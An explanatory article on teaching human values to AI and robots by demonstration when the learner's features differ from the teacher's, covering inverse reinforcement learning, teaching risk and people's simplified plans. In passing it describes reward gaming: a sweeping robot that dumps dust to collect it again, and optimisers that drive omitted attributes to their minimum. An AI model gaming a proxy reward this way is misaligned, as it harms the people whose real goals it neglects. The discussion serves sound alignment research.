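# Teaching human values to AI by demonstration when human and machine represent the world differently

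## What does it mean to teach values by demonstration, and what must teacher and learner share?

Learning from demonstration, also known as imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a family of methods in which a person (the teacher) performs a task well and a machine (the learner) works out from a recording how to act, or what the teacher was trying to achieve. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to do than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else, and although both researchers could drive, they did not believe they could write down the exact trade-off. People find their values even harder to write down, which is why demonstration is an appealing way to teach them.

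Suppose a woman guides a robot arm to carry a full mug of coffee across her desk. She keeps the mug level and moves it around her open laptop instead of over it. The robot measures only the distance between the mug and its destination, so its record of the demonstration omits the tilt and the laptop, and shows a mug taking a long route for no apparent reason. This example is invented, but it is close to the research. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a robot and a coffee mug. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table near a laptop.

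### States, rewards and features

Researchers describe such a task with a few terms. A *state* is a full description of one moment, here the positions of the arm, mug and laptop, and the angle of the mug. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning one joint by a few degrees. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions that the teacher offers as an example of good behaviour.

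A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is, and in most of this work it stands in for the teacher's values. Later rewards count for less: the theory multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state on which the reward may depend. The usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

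R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. Add up each feature over the whole course of action, discounting as you go, and average over whatever the policy and the world leave to chance. The resulting list of totals, written μ(π) for a policy π, is the policy's *feature expectations*. Since the reward is linear in the features, the total reward to expect from the policy is simply w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same score, however different they look.

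For the mug, take three features that each run from 0 to 1. "Level" is 1 when the mug is upright and 0 when it lies on its side. "Clear" is 0 when the mug is above the laptop and 1 otherwise. "Near" is 0 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 1 at the goal. Let the woman's weights be 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, let γ be 0.9, and let each carry last three moments. On the straight route, the mug is above the laptop only at the second moment, so the route's total for "clear" is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The detour brings the mug no nearer to the goal until the last moment, which lowers its total for "near".

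| Carry | Level | Clear | Near | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop, mug level | 2.71 | 1.81 | 1.26 | 3.43 |
| Around the laptop, mug level | 2.71 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 3.88 |
| Around the laptop, mug on its side | 0 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 2.08 |

By her weights the level detour is best, and that is the carry she demonstrates.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

*Behavioural cloning* doesn't use a reward function. It treats the demonstration as a list of worked examples, each pairing a state with what the teacher did in it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The engineer collects the pairs, then chooses a type of model for the policy (often a neural network) and a loss, which measures the gap between the model's actions and the teacher's. The engineer then adjusts the model until the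 loss is small.

The well-known weakness of cloning is drift. A small error takes the arm to a position the teacher never visited, where the model has no example to follow and so makes a larger error. One remedy is DAgger, in which the robot acts on its own policy, the teacher says what she would have done in the states it reached, and the model is retrained on the enlarged set. This gives the robot examples for more states but no new features to describe them with, so a robot that measures only distance will have more examples of detours it can't explain.

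*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, so good behaviour alone never determines a single reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the teacher's.

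Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with this. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations match the teacher's, and it uses guesses about the reward only as a means to that end:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations, to estimate the teacher's feature expectations.
2. Pick any policy to begin with and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
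4. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 3.

In the mug example, the first, random policy might spill the coffee. The teacher does much better on "level", so step 3 weights that feature heavily, and the next policy keeps the mug upright but passes over the laptop. The weights then shift towards "clear", and the process repeats until no choice of weights makes the teacher score much better than every policy in the collection. The designer can then pick a policy by inspection, or the learner can choose one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the teacher's. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, also matches features, but selects the matching policy whose actions are as random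 as possible. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time.

### Why matching is enough when both sides share the features

The proof takes one line. Write μ_T for the teacher's feature expectations and μ_L for the learner's, and suppose that they lie within ε of each other. Then for any weights w of length at most 1,

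|w · μ_T − w · μ_L| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_T − μ_L‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two lists of numbers never exceeds the product of their lengths. The mug's weights have length exactly 1, since 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. To get the distance between the learner's list of totals and the woman's, square the gap in each of the three totals, add the squares and take the square root. If that distance is at most 0.1, the learner loses at most 0.1 of total reward. The inequality holds for *every* such w. The learner need not know how much the woman cares about the laptop compared with the coffee, because whatever the answer is, a policy that matches her on both will do about as well as hers. (When the teacher's totals are themselves an estimate, accurate to within ε, the two errors add and the guarantee becomes 2ε, as Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) note in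 *Learner-aware Teaching*.)

Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations suffice. For k features and a probability of at least 1 − δ of success, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For the mug, with ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, that comes to about 11,500 demonstrations, too many to be practical. But the bound covers the worst case, and the algorithm needed far fewer in experiments. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each, it approached the teacher's performance after only a few demonstrations. A learner that repeated whatever the teacher had done in the same cell, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. In a driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced each of five styles from two minutes of demonstrated driving.

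In the simulator experiment, one of the two researchers did the driving. The researchers had also chosen the features, which were the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. They defined the driving styles in those terms, for instance "drive in the right lane, but go off-road to avoid hitting cars". Teacher and learner shared a description of the road because the same people supplied both the demonstrations and the features. The experiment is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show what happens when the teacher had no part in the design.

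### The assumption inside the guarantee

The robot that tracks only distance has just one of the table's three feature columns, "near", and in that column the level detour and the tipped detour both score 0.81. If the robot carries the mug on its side around the laptop, it matches the teacher perfectly, with ε equal to zero. But it spills the coffee, and by the woman's own weights it scores 2.08, compared with her 3.88. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, since each would add another 0.81 to the record.

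So the guarantee requires the learner to count the features that the teacher's reward depends on. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, focus on this assumption and argue that it fails in many real applications. A human driver may think in terms such as "that cyclist is wobbling", while the car has distance sensors and cameras. Abbeel and Ng considered a milder failure, in which the true reward equals a weighted sum of the learner's features plus some remainder. Their algorithm then falls short of the teacher by an amount at most proportional to the largest remainder in any state. This bound is reassuring when the remainder is a detail, but on the woman's desk the remainder is the tilt and the laptop, which are most of what she cares about.

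Designers could avoid choosing features by giving the learner every pixel and joint angle. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for each pair of state and action, a learner can represent any reward function. Bobu and colleagues, who reviewed over a hundred papers on robot learning in 2024, accept that raw observations may contain everything the person cares about, but argue that a learner would need an impractically large and varied set of demonstrations to find it. With fewer, it tends to learn coincidental patterns. If the laptop was on the left in every recording, "keep to the right" explains the detours as well as "avoid the laptop" does, and only recordings with the laptop elsewhere could show which rule is correct.

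The condition also applies to behavioural cloning, even though cloning leaves out the reward. The teacher and the clone each act on their own representation, or internal description, of the situation. If the clone's representation omits the laptop, the clone cannot tell which desks call for a detour.

Most current systems are in this position. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's report on a robot model with about five billion parameters, states that developers most often train general-purpose robot policies on demonstrations. Training raises the probability of the recorded actions, given the camera images, the joint positions and a prompt. The company now also uses failed attempts, the robots' own runs and videos of people, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes so that the model can tell good examples from poor ones. Demonstration still appeals to researchers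 for the same reason it did in 2004, which is that some things are easier to show than to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) classes behavioural cloning as a type of supervised fine-tuning. Developers of language models also use the term supervised fine-tuning for training a model on example replies, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In both fields, the network forms its own description from the data, so nobody needs to write out a list of features, but it becomes harder to check whether that description includes what the teacher cared about.

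### Five kinds of mismatch

Teacher and learner can fail to share a description in several ways, and the woman's desk has room for all of them.

1. The learner lacks a feature. The robot has no measurement of tilt. Bobu and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, mention a robot with no model of fragility whose owner is trying to teach it to handle fragile things with care.
2. The teacher acts on a false or simplified picture. She thinks the mug is full when it is empty, or she plans around the laptop and gives no thought to its cable.
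3. The two differ in senses, bodies or information. She feels the weight of the coffee through the handle; the robot has a camera, and a gripper that may be unable to make the movements of her wrist.
4. They group the same things differently. She divides the objects on the desk into those that coffee would ruin and those it would not. The robot detects every one of them, but sorts them by height.
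5. One has a concept with no counterpart in the other. The mug is an heirloom, and no combination of positions and angles amounts to that.

Haug and colleagues measure the first of these with a number they call the teaching risk, and Bobu and colleagues propose a general measure of how easily one can recover a person's representation from a robot's. Neither kind of measure would by itself solve the problem of the mistaken teacher. Suppose the robot has all the features it needs, knows that the mug is empty, and wrongly assumes that the woman knows it too. It will conclude that she likes keeping mugs level for its own sake.

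### What "values" means in this literature

Most of this work represents a person's values as a short list of weights for a small task. Bobu and colleagues use "value alignment" to mean that a robot does well by the objective the person actually has, rather than by a badly specified substitute. In their example of a substitute, a sweeping robot earns reward for each bit of dust it collects, so it dumps the dust out and sweeps it up again. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express this as a function of the states. Their weights on lanes and collisions substitute for that happiness within the driving task.

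Such a list leaves out a good deal. A weight of 2/3 on "clear" may be right for this desk, but it does not record why the woman protects the laptop, or whether she would sacrifice it to keep hot coffee off a child. It also leaves out other people's claims on the robot and the possibility that she would change her mind on reflection. The method does not distinguish good values from bad ones either. One of the five driving styles was to hit as many cars as possible. From two minutes of demonstration, the algorithm produced a reward function with a positive weight on collisions and a policy that also hit cars.

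## How much can go wrong when the learner cannot see what the teacher cares about?

A robot that measures only how near a mug is to its goal can match a woman's demonstration perfectly by that measure and still spill her coffee. How much she loses depends on which features the robot lacks and how heavily she weighs them. Haug and colleagues expressed this as a number between 0 and 1, called the teaching risk, and used it to prove bounds on the learner's loss.

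### The worldview as a matrix

Haug and colleagues keep the usual weighted sum of k features, w* · φ(s), and scale the teacher's weight vector w* to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix with k columns and one row for each number the learner receives. They call A the learner's *worldview*.

For the robot that measures only distance, A is the single row (0 0 1), which picks "near" out of "level", "clear" and "near". A row can also blend features. Suppose another robot measures distance and also has a "carefulness" reading that adds "level" to "clear". Its worldview has the rows (1 1 0) and (0 0 1), and it can't tell a tipped mug clear of the laptop from a level mug above it.

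The teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations match the teacher's after A is applied to both, so that Aμ(π_L) ≈ Aμ(π_T). Any algorithm that achieves this works, including Abbeel and Ng's. The model also assumes that the teacher knows the task, the true weights and A.

### A corridor with five cells

The paper's example is a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each time step. At either end it can only turn back. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The learner has only the feature for the middle cell.

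The best policy heads for the right-hand end and then shuttles between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image heads for the left-hand end and shuttles between cells 1 and 2. Both pass through the middle equally often, so this learner cannot tell them apart and can match a demonstration of the best policy perfectly by following its mirror image. Haug and colleagues rank the policies without giving their values, but these can be calculated from the listed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is worth 6.20, averaged over the starting cells. Reflection reverses the sign of every reward, so the mirror image is worth −6.20, the lowest value of any policy in the corridor.

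Now let the teacher be more cautious. She goes to the middle and shuttles between cells 3 and 4.

| Demonstration | Total for the middle cell | True value | Value of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right-hand end, then between cells 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| To the middle, then between cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The cautious demonstration is worth less than the best behaviour, but it leaves the learner less freedom. The agent has to move at every step, so it can be in the middle at most every other step, and the highest total any policy can reach is 4.65. To match that total, the learner must keep returning to the middle and can choose only which side to step out to. The worst outcome is then −2.09 instead of −6.20. The best behaviour is therefore not the safest one to demonstrate, which is one reason to tailor demonstrations to the learner.

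But the advantage holds only in the worst case. A learner that tossed a coin to choose between a demonstration and its mirror image would average zero with either demonstration. So would a maximum causal entropy learner, because the most random matching policy treats left and right alike.

### Teaching risk

The *kernel* of A is the set of all changes to the features that leave the learner's numbers as they were. For the distance-only robot, it contains every change in tilt and every change in the mug's position relative to the laptop, in any combination. The *teaching risk* is the most reward that can hang on a kernel change of length 1:

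ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v in the kernel of A with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

This equals the length of the projection of the teacher's weights, w*, onto the kernel, which is the set of directions the learner cannot see. It is 0 when nothing the learner misses matters to the teacher, and 1 when the learner can see nothing that matters to her.

When A only drops features, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the missing features. The woman's weights for "level" and "clear" are 2/3 each, so the distance-only robot has a teaching risk of √(4/9 + 4/9) ≈ 0.94. Adding a tilt sensor would lower it to 0.67. In the corridor, the only cell the learner can see has a weight of zero, so w* lies in the kernel of A and the risk is 1.

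The robot with the carefulness reading has a teaching risk of zero. The only change it can't detect is a one-for-one trade of "level" against "clear", which makes no difference to the woman because she gives the two equal weight. If she cared more about the laptop than about the coffee, the same robot would have some risk. Teaching risk therefore depends on both the learner and the particular values being taught, so we can't measure it by counting missing sensors.

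### What a low risk guarantees

Suppose the learner comes within ε of the teacher in its own view, so that ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖ < ε. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues then limits the true loss:

|w* · μ_T − w* · μ_L| < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a direction perpendicular to its kernel. If a sensor reports tilt at a tenth of its true size, σ(A) is at most 0.1, and a mismatch of 0.05 in the reading can correspond to a true difference of 0.5 in tilt.

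The proof splits the gap between teacher and learner into what A registers and what it erases.

1. Write μ_T − μ_L as u + v, with v in the kernel and u perpendicular to it.
2. Since A turns v into zero, Au is the whole of the visible mismatch and is shorter than ε. So u itself is shorter than ε/σ(A). The weights have length 1, so u changes the reward by less than ε/σ(A).
3. The hidden part v is no longer than the diameter, and by the definition of teaching risk each unit of its length changes the reward by at most ρ. So v changes the reward by at most ρ times the diameter.
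4. Add the two.

When the learner has every feature at its true scale, σ is 1 and ρ is 0, and the formula reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the loss is at most ε. More demonstrations and longer training can shrink ε, but they don't affect the formula's other term, which depends only on the worldview, the weights and the task.

The corridor is small enough to check how tight the bound is. The table below covers the case where the demonstration is the best policy, the rewards keep their original scale, and the learner matches the demonstration perfectly in its own view of the world.

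| Features the learner has | Teaching risk | Loss that Theorem 1 allows | Largest loss that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 (the middle) | 1 | 13.12 | 12.41 |
| Cell 4 | 0.95 | 12.45 | 4.11 |
| Cell 5 | 0.77 | 10.16 | 0 |
| All but cell 5 | 0.63 | 8.30 | 0 |
| All but cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is nearly exact for the learner in the original example. It improves on Abbeel and Ng's bound, which depends on the largest unexplained reward in any one state. That reward is 1 here, and if it can count against the learner at every moment, their bound only limits the loss to 20.

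For other learners, the bound is far above the actual loss. A learner whose only feature is cell 5 loses nothing, because the best policy visits that cell more often than any other policy does, and the learner can match it only by copying it. A learner with every feature except cell 5 also loses nothing. The agent is always in some cell, so the discounted totals for the five cells add up to 10, and matching four of them also matches the fifth. Yet this learner's teaching risk is 0.63, because the kernel includes the change "more of cell 5, the same of everything else", which no policy can produce. The kernel depends only on the learner's features, but the possible loss also depends on what policies can do in the environment.

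### When good behaviour looks like a mistake

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns demonstrations for which an IRL learner can find no explanation. If the teaching risk is above zero, it states, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward function that the learner can build from its own features. (One has to leave out the reward of zero everywhere.)

The original corridor learner, for example, can attach a positive or a negative weight to the middle cell. If the weight is positive, the best policy stays around the middle and its total for visits to that cell is 4.65. A negative weight makes it best to avoid the cell, which reduces the total to 0.2, from the unavoidable visit when the agent starts there. Neither weight makes the teacher's total of 0.54 optimal.

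The proof assumes that the achievable feature expectations form a solid body with a smooth surface, like an egg. Each point on an egg's surface is the furthest point in exactly one direction, so if the learner's reward points even slightly away from the true one, its best policy sits at a different point. But problems with finitely many states and actions don't have this shape. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the discounted visit counts in such problems form a polytope, a body with flat faces and corners. Feature expectations are weighted sums of visit counts, so they form a polytope too. A corner is the furthest point for a range of directions, so a reward can be somewhat wrong and still select the right policy.

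Proposition 1 therefore does not hold for all finite problems, and Haug and colleagues' own corridor is a counterexample. The learner with only cell 5 has a risk of 0.77, but the teacher's policy is optimal if the learner gives that cell a positive weight. Four learners in the table above have positive risk, and the proposition's conclusion holds only for the one with the middle cell.

The corners may also explain how the harm begins. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards at varying distances from the true reward, in grids, trees and random environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They attribute the fall to the angle between the two rewards, measured after removing the parts that no policy can affect. Below a critical angle the optimal policy does not change, and beyond it the policy jumps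 to another corner. Teaching risk is closely related to this angle. It is the sine of the smallest angle between w* and any reward that the learner can express. A moderate risk may therefore do no harm in one task and a great deal in another.

Theorem 2 is more robust, since its proof doesn't use the smooth surface. For some list of weights of length 1 on the learner's features, the teacher's optimal policy falls short of the best policy by at most

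diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any direction. The argument splits w* into a visible and a hidden part. The teacher's policy is optimal overall, so a rival that beats it on the visible part must lose at least as much on the hidden part, and the hidden part is worth at most ρ times the diameter. The remaining factors come from rescaling the visible part, whose length is √(1 − ρ²), into weights of length 1 in the learner's own terms. At low risk, then, a learner can regard a good demonstration as nearly optimal under at least one reward. At a risk of 1 the denominator is zero and the theorem sets no limit.

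In medicine, researchers often use IRL to infer doctors' goals from treatment records, and a missing feature can make sound decisions look careless. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, researchers using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

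Benac and colleagues' method instead assumes that the doctors act almost optimally and estimates how much information must be missing from the records for that to be true. The algorithm fits one reward function, a neural network, to the recorded data and freezes it. It then searches for the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that would make the remaining decisions look optimal. The researchers report that in tests on navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive-care records, the adjustments grew in proportion to what was missing and changed little when the missing features were unimportant.

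This approach doesn't require A, the true weights or linear rewards. However, it can detect a gap only where the gap makes behaviour look inconsistent. Nothing in a record of distances explains why her detours vary from desk to desk, so the method would detect that something was missing. But she keeps the mug level on every route, so this habit causes no inconsistency in the record for the method to detect.

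### Learners with random worldviews

Haug and colleagues tested whether teaching risk predicts performance, using 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks of four cells, with one feature per block. They drew five random worldview matrices for each number of rows from 1 to 100. Each learner then used a variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to try to match the optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward. The researchers repeated this with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and plotted each learner's performance against its teaching risk.

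In all three plots, the spread of performance narrowed as the risk fell. High-risk learners were unpredictable, but many did well, and Haug and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 is overly conservative in general. The theorem has to cover the worst case, in which the learner's policy differs from the teacher's by the full diameter and the whole difference runs along the hidden part of the teacher's weights. A learner that picks a matching policy without regard to the hidden features will seldom land in that case.

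The experiment probably also overstates how well learners would do in practice. Each row of random numbers mixes all 100 features, so a learner with many rows gets some information about every feature. If the rows point in uniformly random directions, a learner with 50 of them has a risk of about √(1 − 50/100) = 0.71, yet no single feature is completely hidden from it. A robot without a tilt sensor gets no information about tilt. The plots are therefore good evidence that performance becomes more predictable as risk falls, but weaker evidence about learners whose gaps are systematic, as the gaps of real sensors tend to be.

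Learners at high risk also found it easier to do well when rewards were discounted less (a larger γ). If later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, an agent only has to know of some good cell and can take its time getting there, whereas heavy discounting means it must reach one quickly and so must know where the nearby ones are. A reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value at γ = 0.9, but only a thousandth at γ = 0.5. This is a tendency in random grids and guarantees nothing in a particular case. In the corridor, for example, the mirror image is the worst policy at every discount factor.

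*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reports a similar result for a different kind of task, classification, in which a teacher reveals some labelled examples and a student labels the rest. The students were either simulated or people taught by a machine. At a given rate of teacher error, students were more accurate when the teacher's representation was closer to their own, as long as the error rate was not too high.

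### Rewards and views that are not linear

The bounds above apply when the reward is a weighted sum and the learner's view is a matrix. Haug and colleagues left other cases to future work. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Weinberger and colleagues, 2023) extends Theorem 1 to a learner with several views of the teacher. Its motivating example is a kitchen robot that can watch a cook from the side to see how the knife moves, or from the front to see where the fingers are. If each view is a matrix, one can stack the matrices and apply the theorem to the result. When the views together determine every feature, a learner that matches the teacher perfectly in each view is guaranteed to perform as well as the teacher.

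That guarantee disappears once the reward is nonlinear, as Klein and colleagues' counterexample shows when adapted to the mug. Suppose the woman gives a carry a reward of 1 if the mug is both level and clear of the laptop, and 0 otherwise. One policy achieves both on half its trips and neither on the other half, so it averages 0.5. Another keeps the mug level on half its trips and clear of the laptop on the other half, but never both at once, so it averages 0. A robot that tracks the two features separately can't distinguish these policies, because each feature is satisfied half the time under both. Even if it has every relevant feature and matches the demonstrated feature averages perfectly, it may fail on every trip.

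A nonlinear view can do similar harm even if the reward is linear and the view preserves all the information. Suppose the reward is a positive quantity x, and the learner records x². If the teacher always produces 5, the learner records an average of 25. A learner that produces 1 and 7 equally often matches that average, but its average reward is 4 instead of 5. Klein and colleagues identify a class of nonlinear rewards for which the learner can still succeed. The features that interact in the reward must appear together in one view, and the learner must match the probabilities of whole sequences of features, not just their averages.

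Klein and colleagues' theorem appears to be the only direct extension of the teaching risk so far. There seems to be no version from 2025 or 2026 for nonlinear rewards or learned features, which is a problem for current systems because their networks build their own nonlinear features. Recent theory often keeps the older assumptions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies robots that ask people about preferences their teaching left unclear. It still models the reward as a weighted sum over a given set of candidate features, though these may come from a neural network or a language model. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for a learner that cannot reproduce the teacher's policy, but assumes that the true reward is among those the learner considers. That assumption can fail when the learner is missing a feature.

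### Acting, optimising and knowing the weights

In Haug and colleagues' model, A limits what the learner can compare with the demonstration but not what it can act on. The corridor learner has only the feature for the middle cell, yet it can follow a policy that prescribes different steps in cells 1 and 2. A robot without a tilt sensor is worse off, because it can neither recognise a level mug in the demonstration nor deliberately hold one level. *RAIL* (2026) analyses this harder case for behavioural cloning. If the student can't distinguish two states in which the teacher acts differently, its imitation error cannot reach zero however long it trains, and its mistakes lead it into situations from which it may not recover. The engineer can at least notice the problem from the persistent error, whereas the corridor learner can shuttle at the wrong end with an error of exactly zero.

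Matching leaves hidden features to chance, but a learner that goes further and maximises an inferred reward can sacrifice them for small gains in the visible ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a strong version of this for an agent that can shift resources from one attribute of the world to another. If the agent's objective increases with some attributes and omits the rest, and if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If the mug robot maximises "near", it takes the straight route over the laptop, because that route scores higher on the feature than the detour.

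Calculating the teaching risk requires knowing both A and the teacher's weights, w*. Knowledge of A can be partial. In simulations for *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), the learner ignored one feature and the teacher didn't know which, so the teacher considered a separate model of the learner for each feature it might be missing, plus one for a learner with all of them. Knowing the weights is a more serious problem, because a teacher who can state hers exactly has little need to demonstrate. Taking the worst case over all possible weights doesn't help, because the teacher might care about exactly what the learner cannot see, so the risk is 1 for any learner with any blind spot. Haug and colleagues can use the risk to decide which feature a learner should receive next because they set the weights themselves in simulations.

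## What if the teacher acts on a mistaken or simplified picture of the world?

A learner that represents every feature the teacher cares about can still misread her if she is mistaken about the facts. If she wrongly thinks her mug is full, a robot may conclude from her caution that she likes to keep mugs level. A robot that copies her actions won't draw that conclusion, but it will repeat her mistake. To do better, a learner has to work out how the teacher sees the world as well as what she wants.

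### How people simplify a task before planning

People also leave out things they know perfectly well. The woman may know about the laptop's cable and give it no thought. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified model of a task a *construal*, and propose a rule for which one a person will use. A construal includes some of the task's causes and effects and omits the rest. The person finds the best plan for the simplified task, then carries it out in the real one. The *value of representation* of a construal c is

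VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan, U(π_c) is what it earns in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes and effects the person has to keep in mind.

Suppose the woman loses 5 units if she carries the mug over the laptop and 0.5 on average if she ignores the cable, while a pen on the desk makes no difference to her route. Considering each object takes 1 unit of effort. If she considers nothing, the value is −5.5. Considering only the laptop gives −1.5, since she still risks snagging the cable. Adding the cable gives −2, and adding the pen as well gives −3, so her best construal contains only the laptop. A robot that assumes she planned around everything on the desk will infer that she doesn't mind snagging the cable. She does mind, but the risk was too small to justify the effort of planning around it.

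Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their construal of the maze. This also held when the researchers hid the obstacles once the dot began to move, so that people had to plan the whole route in advance. A later experiment asked people which of two obstacles had been in the maze. People tended to remember even obstacles far from the best route if they mattered for choosing it, which counts against the simpler explanation that people remember whatever they pass. Memory is indirect evidence of what people considered when planning, and the researchers left open how people find a good construal without first considering everything. But the results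 make it hard to defend the usual assumption that a teacher plans with the full task in mind.

### Inferring the construal along with the reward

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, build construals into IRL. A standard Bayesian observer asks how probable each reward function R is, given the recorded behaviour ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

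To work out P(ζ | R), the observer assumes that the demonstrator planned with the true dynamics T, the rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Inverse construal* allows that she planned with some other dynamics T̃, and infers the two together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

In one example, Alice wants a cup of coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard with buildings on every side. She could reach it by walking through one that is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who thinks she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

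Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of observer differ. Suppose Alice goes to her favourite place 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and always goes to the fast-food restaurant when she thinks it is the only one she can reach. Both observers begin with even odds on which place she prefers. The joint observer also gives even odds on whether she knows that such buildings are unlocked. They watch her make three trips in different parts of the city.

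| Trip | Chance that she prefers the bakery, reward-only observer | The same, joint observer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | 50% | 50% |
| Bakery behind an unlocked building; she buys fast food | 5% | 35% |
| Bakery on the street; she goes to the bakery | 50% | 91% |
| Bakery behind an unlocked building; she buys fast food | 5% | 91% |

After one trip, the joint observer still leans the wrong way, though with less confidence. Her preference becomes clear on the trip where she could reach the bakery without knowing anything about the buildings. From then on, ignorance explains all her trips better than a taste for fast food does. The observer can then plan with the true dynamics and lead her through the unlocked building, a route she never demonstrated.

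Rane and colleagues ran much the same test in three grid mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and some square blue blocks with lighter notches that people could walk through. Simulated demonstrators preferred one goal or the other, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, giving four scenarios. In the hardest, the demonstrator preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, and so reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The reward-only model inferred with high confidence that yellow was worth more, while the joint model correctly inferred that pink was. This result is close to guaranteed, because the researchers gave the joint model the two possible construals, one of which was correct.

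The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator preferred pink. In the hardest scenario 70% answered correctly, compared with 98–99% in the other three. People's answers had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's. But each correlation is based on only four scenarios, and a standard 95% interval around 0.757 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, so the difference is weak evidence. The 70% is more informative, since most people avoided an error that the reward-only model made with high confidence. However, the researchers had told participants that people always pick their preferred colour if they think they can reach it, and that some might not be paying attention to the notches. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone's construal when prompted, but not that they would do so unprompted.

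Alice's behaviour at least fits a reward function, though the wrong one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, describe a case where the fit is poor. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, on a small grid with traffic cones and parked cars. They gave an IRL learner the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust for random errors and impatience. The driver had used two icy patches between the cones about equally often, but the best-fitting policy largely avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward function, with a separate number for every state and action, could have reproduced the driving exactly, but it would not have predicted how she would drive on another road.

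### A bound that is too loose to help

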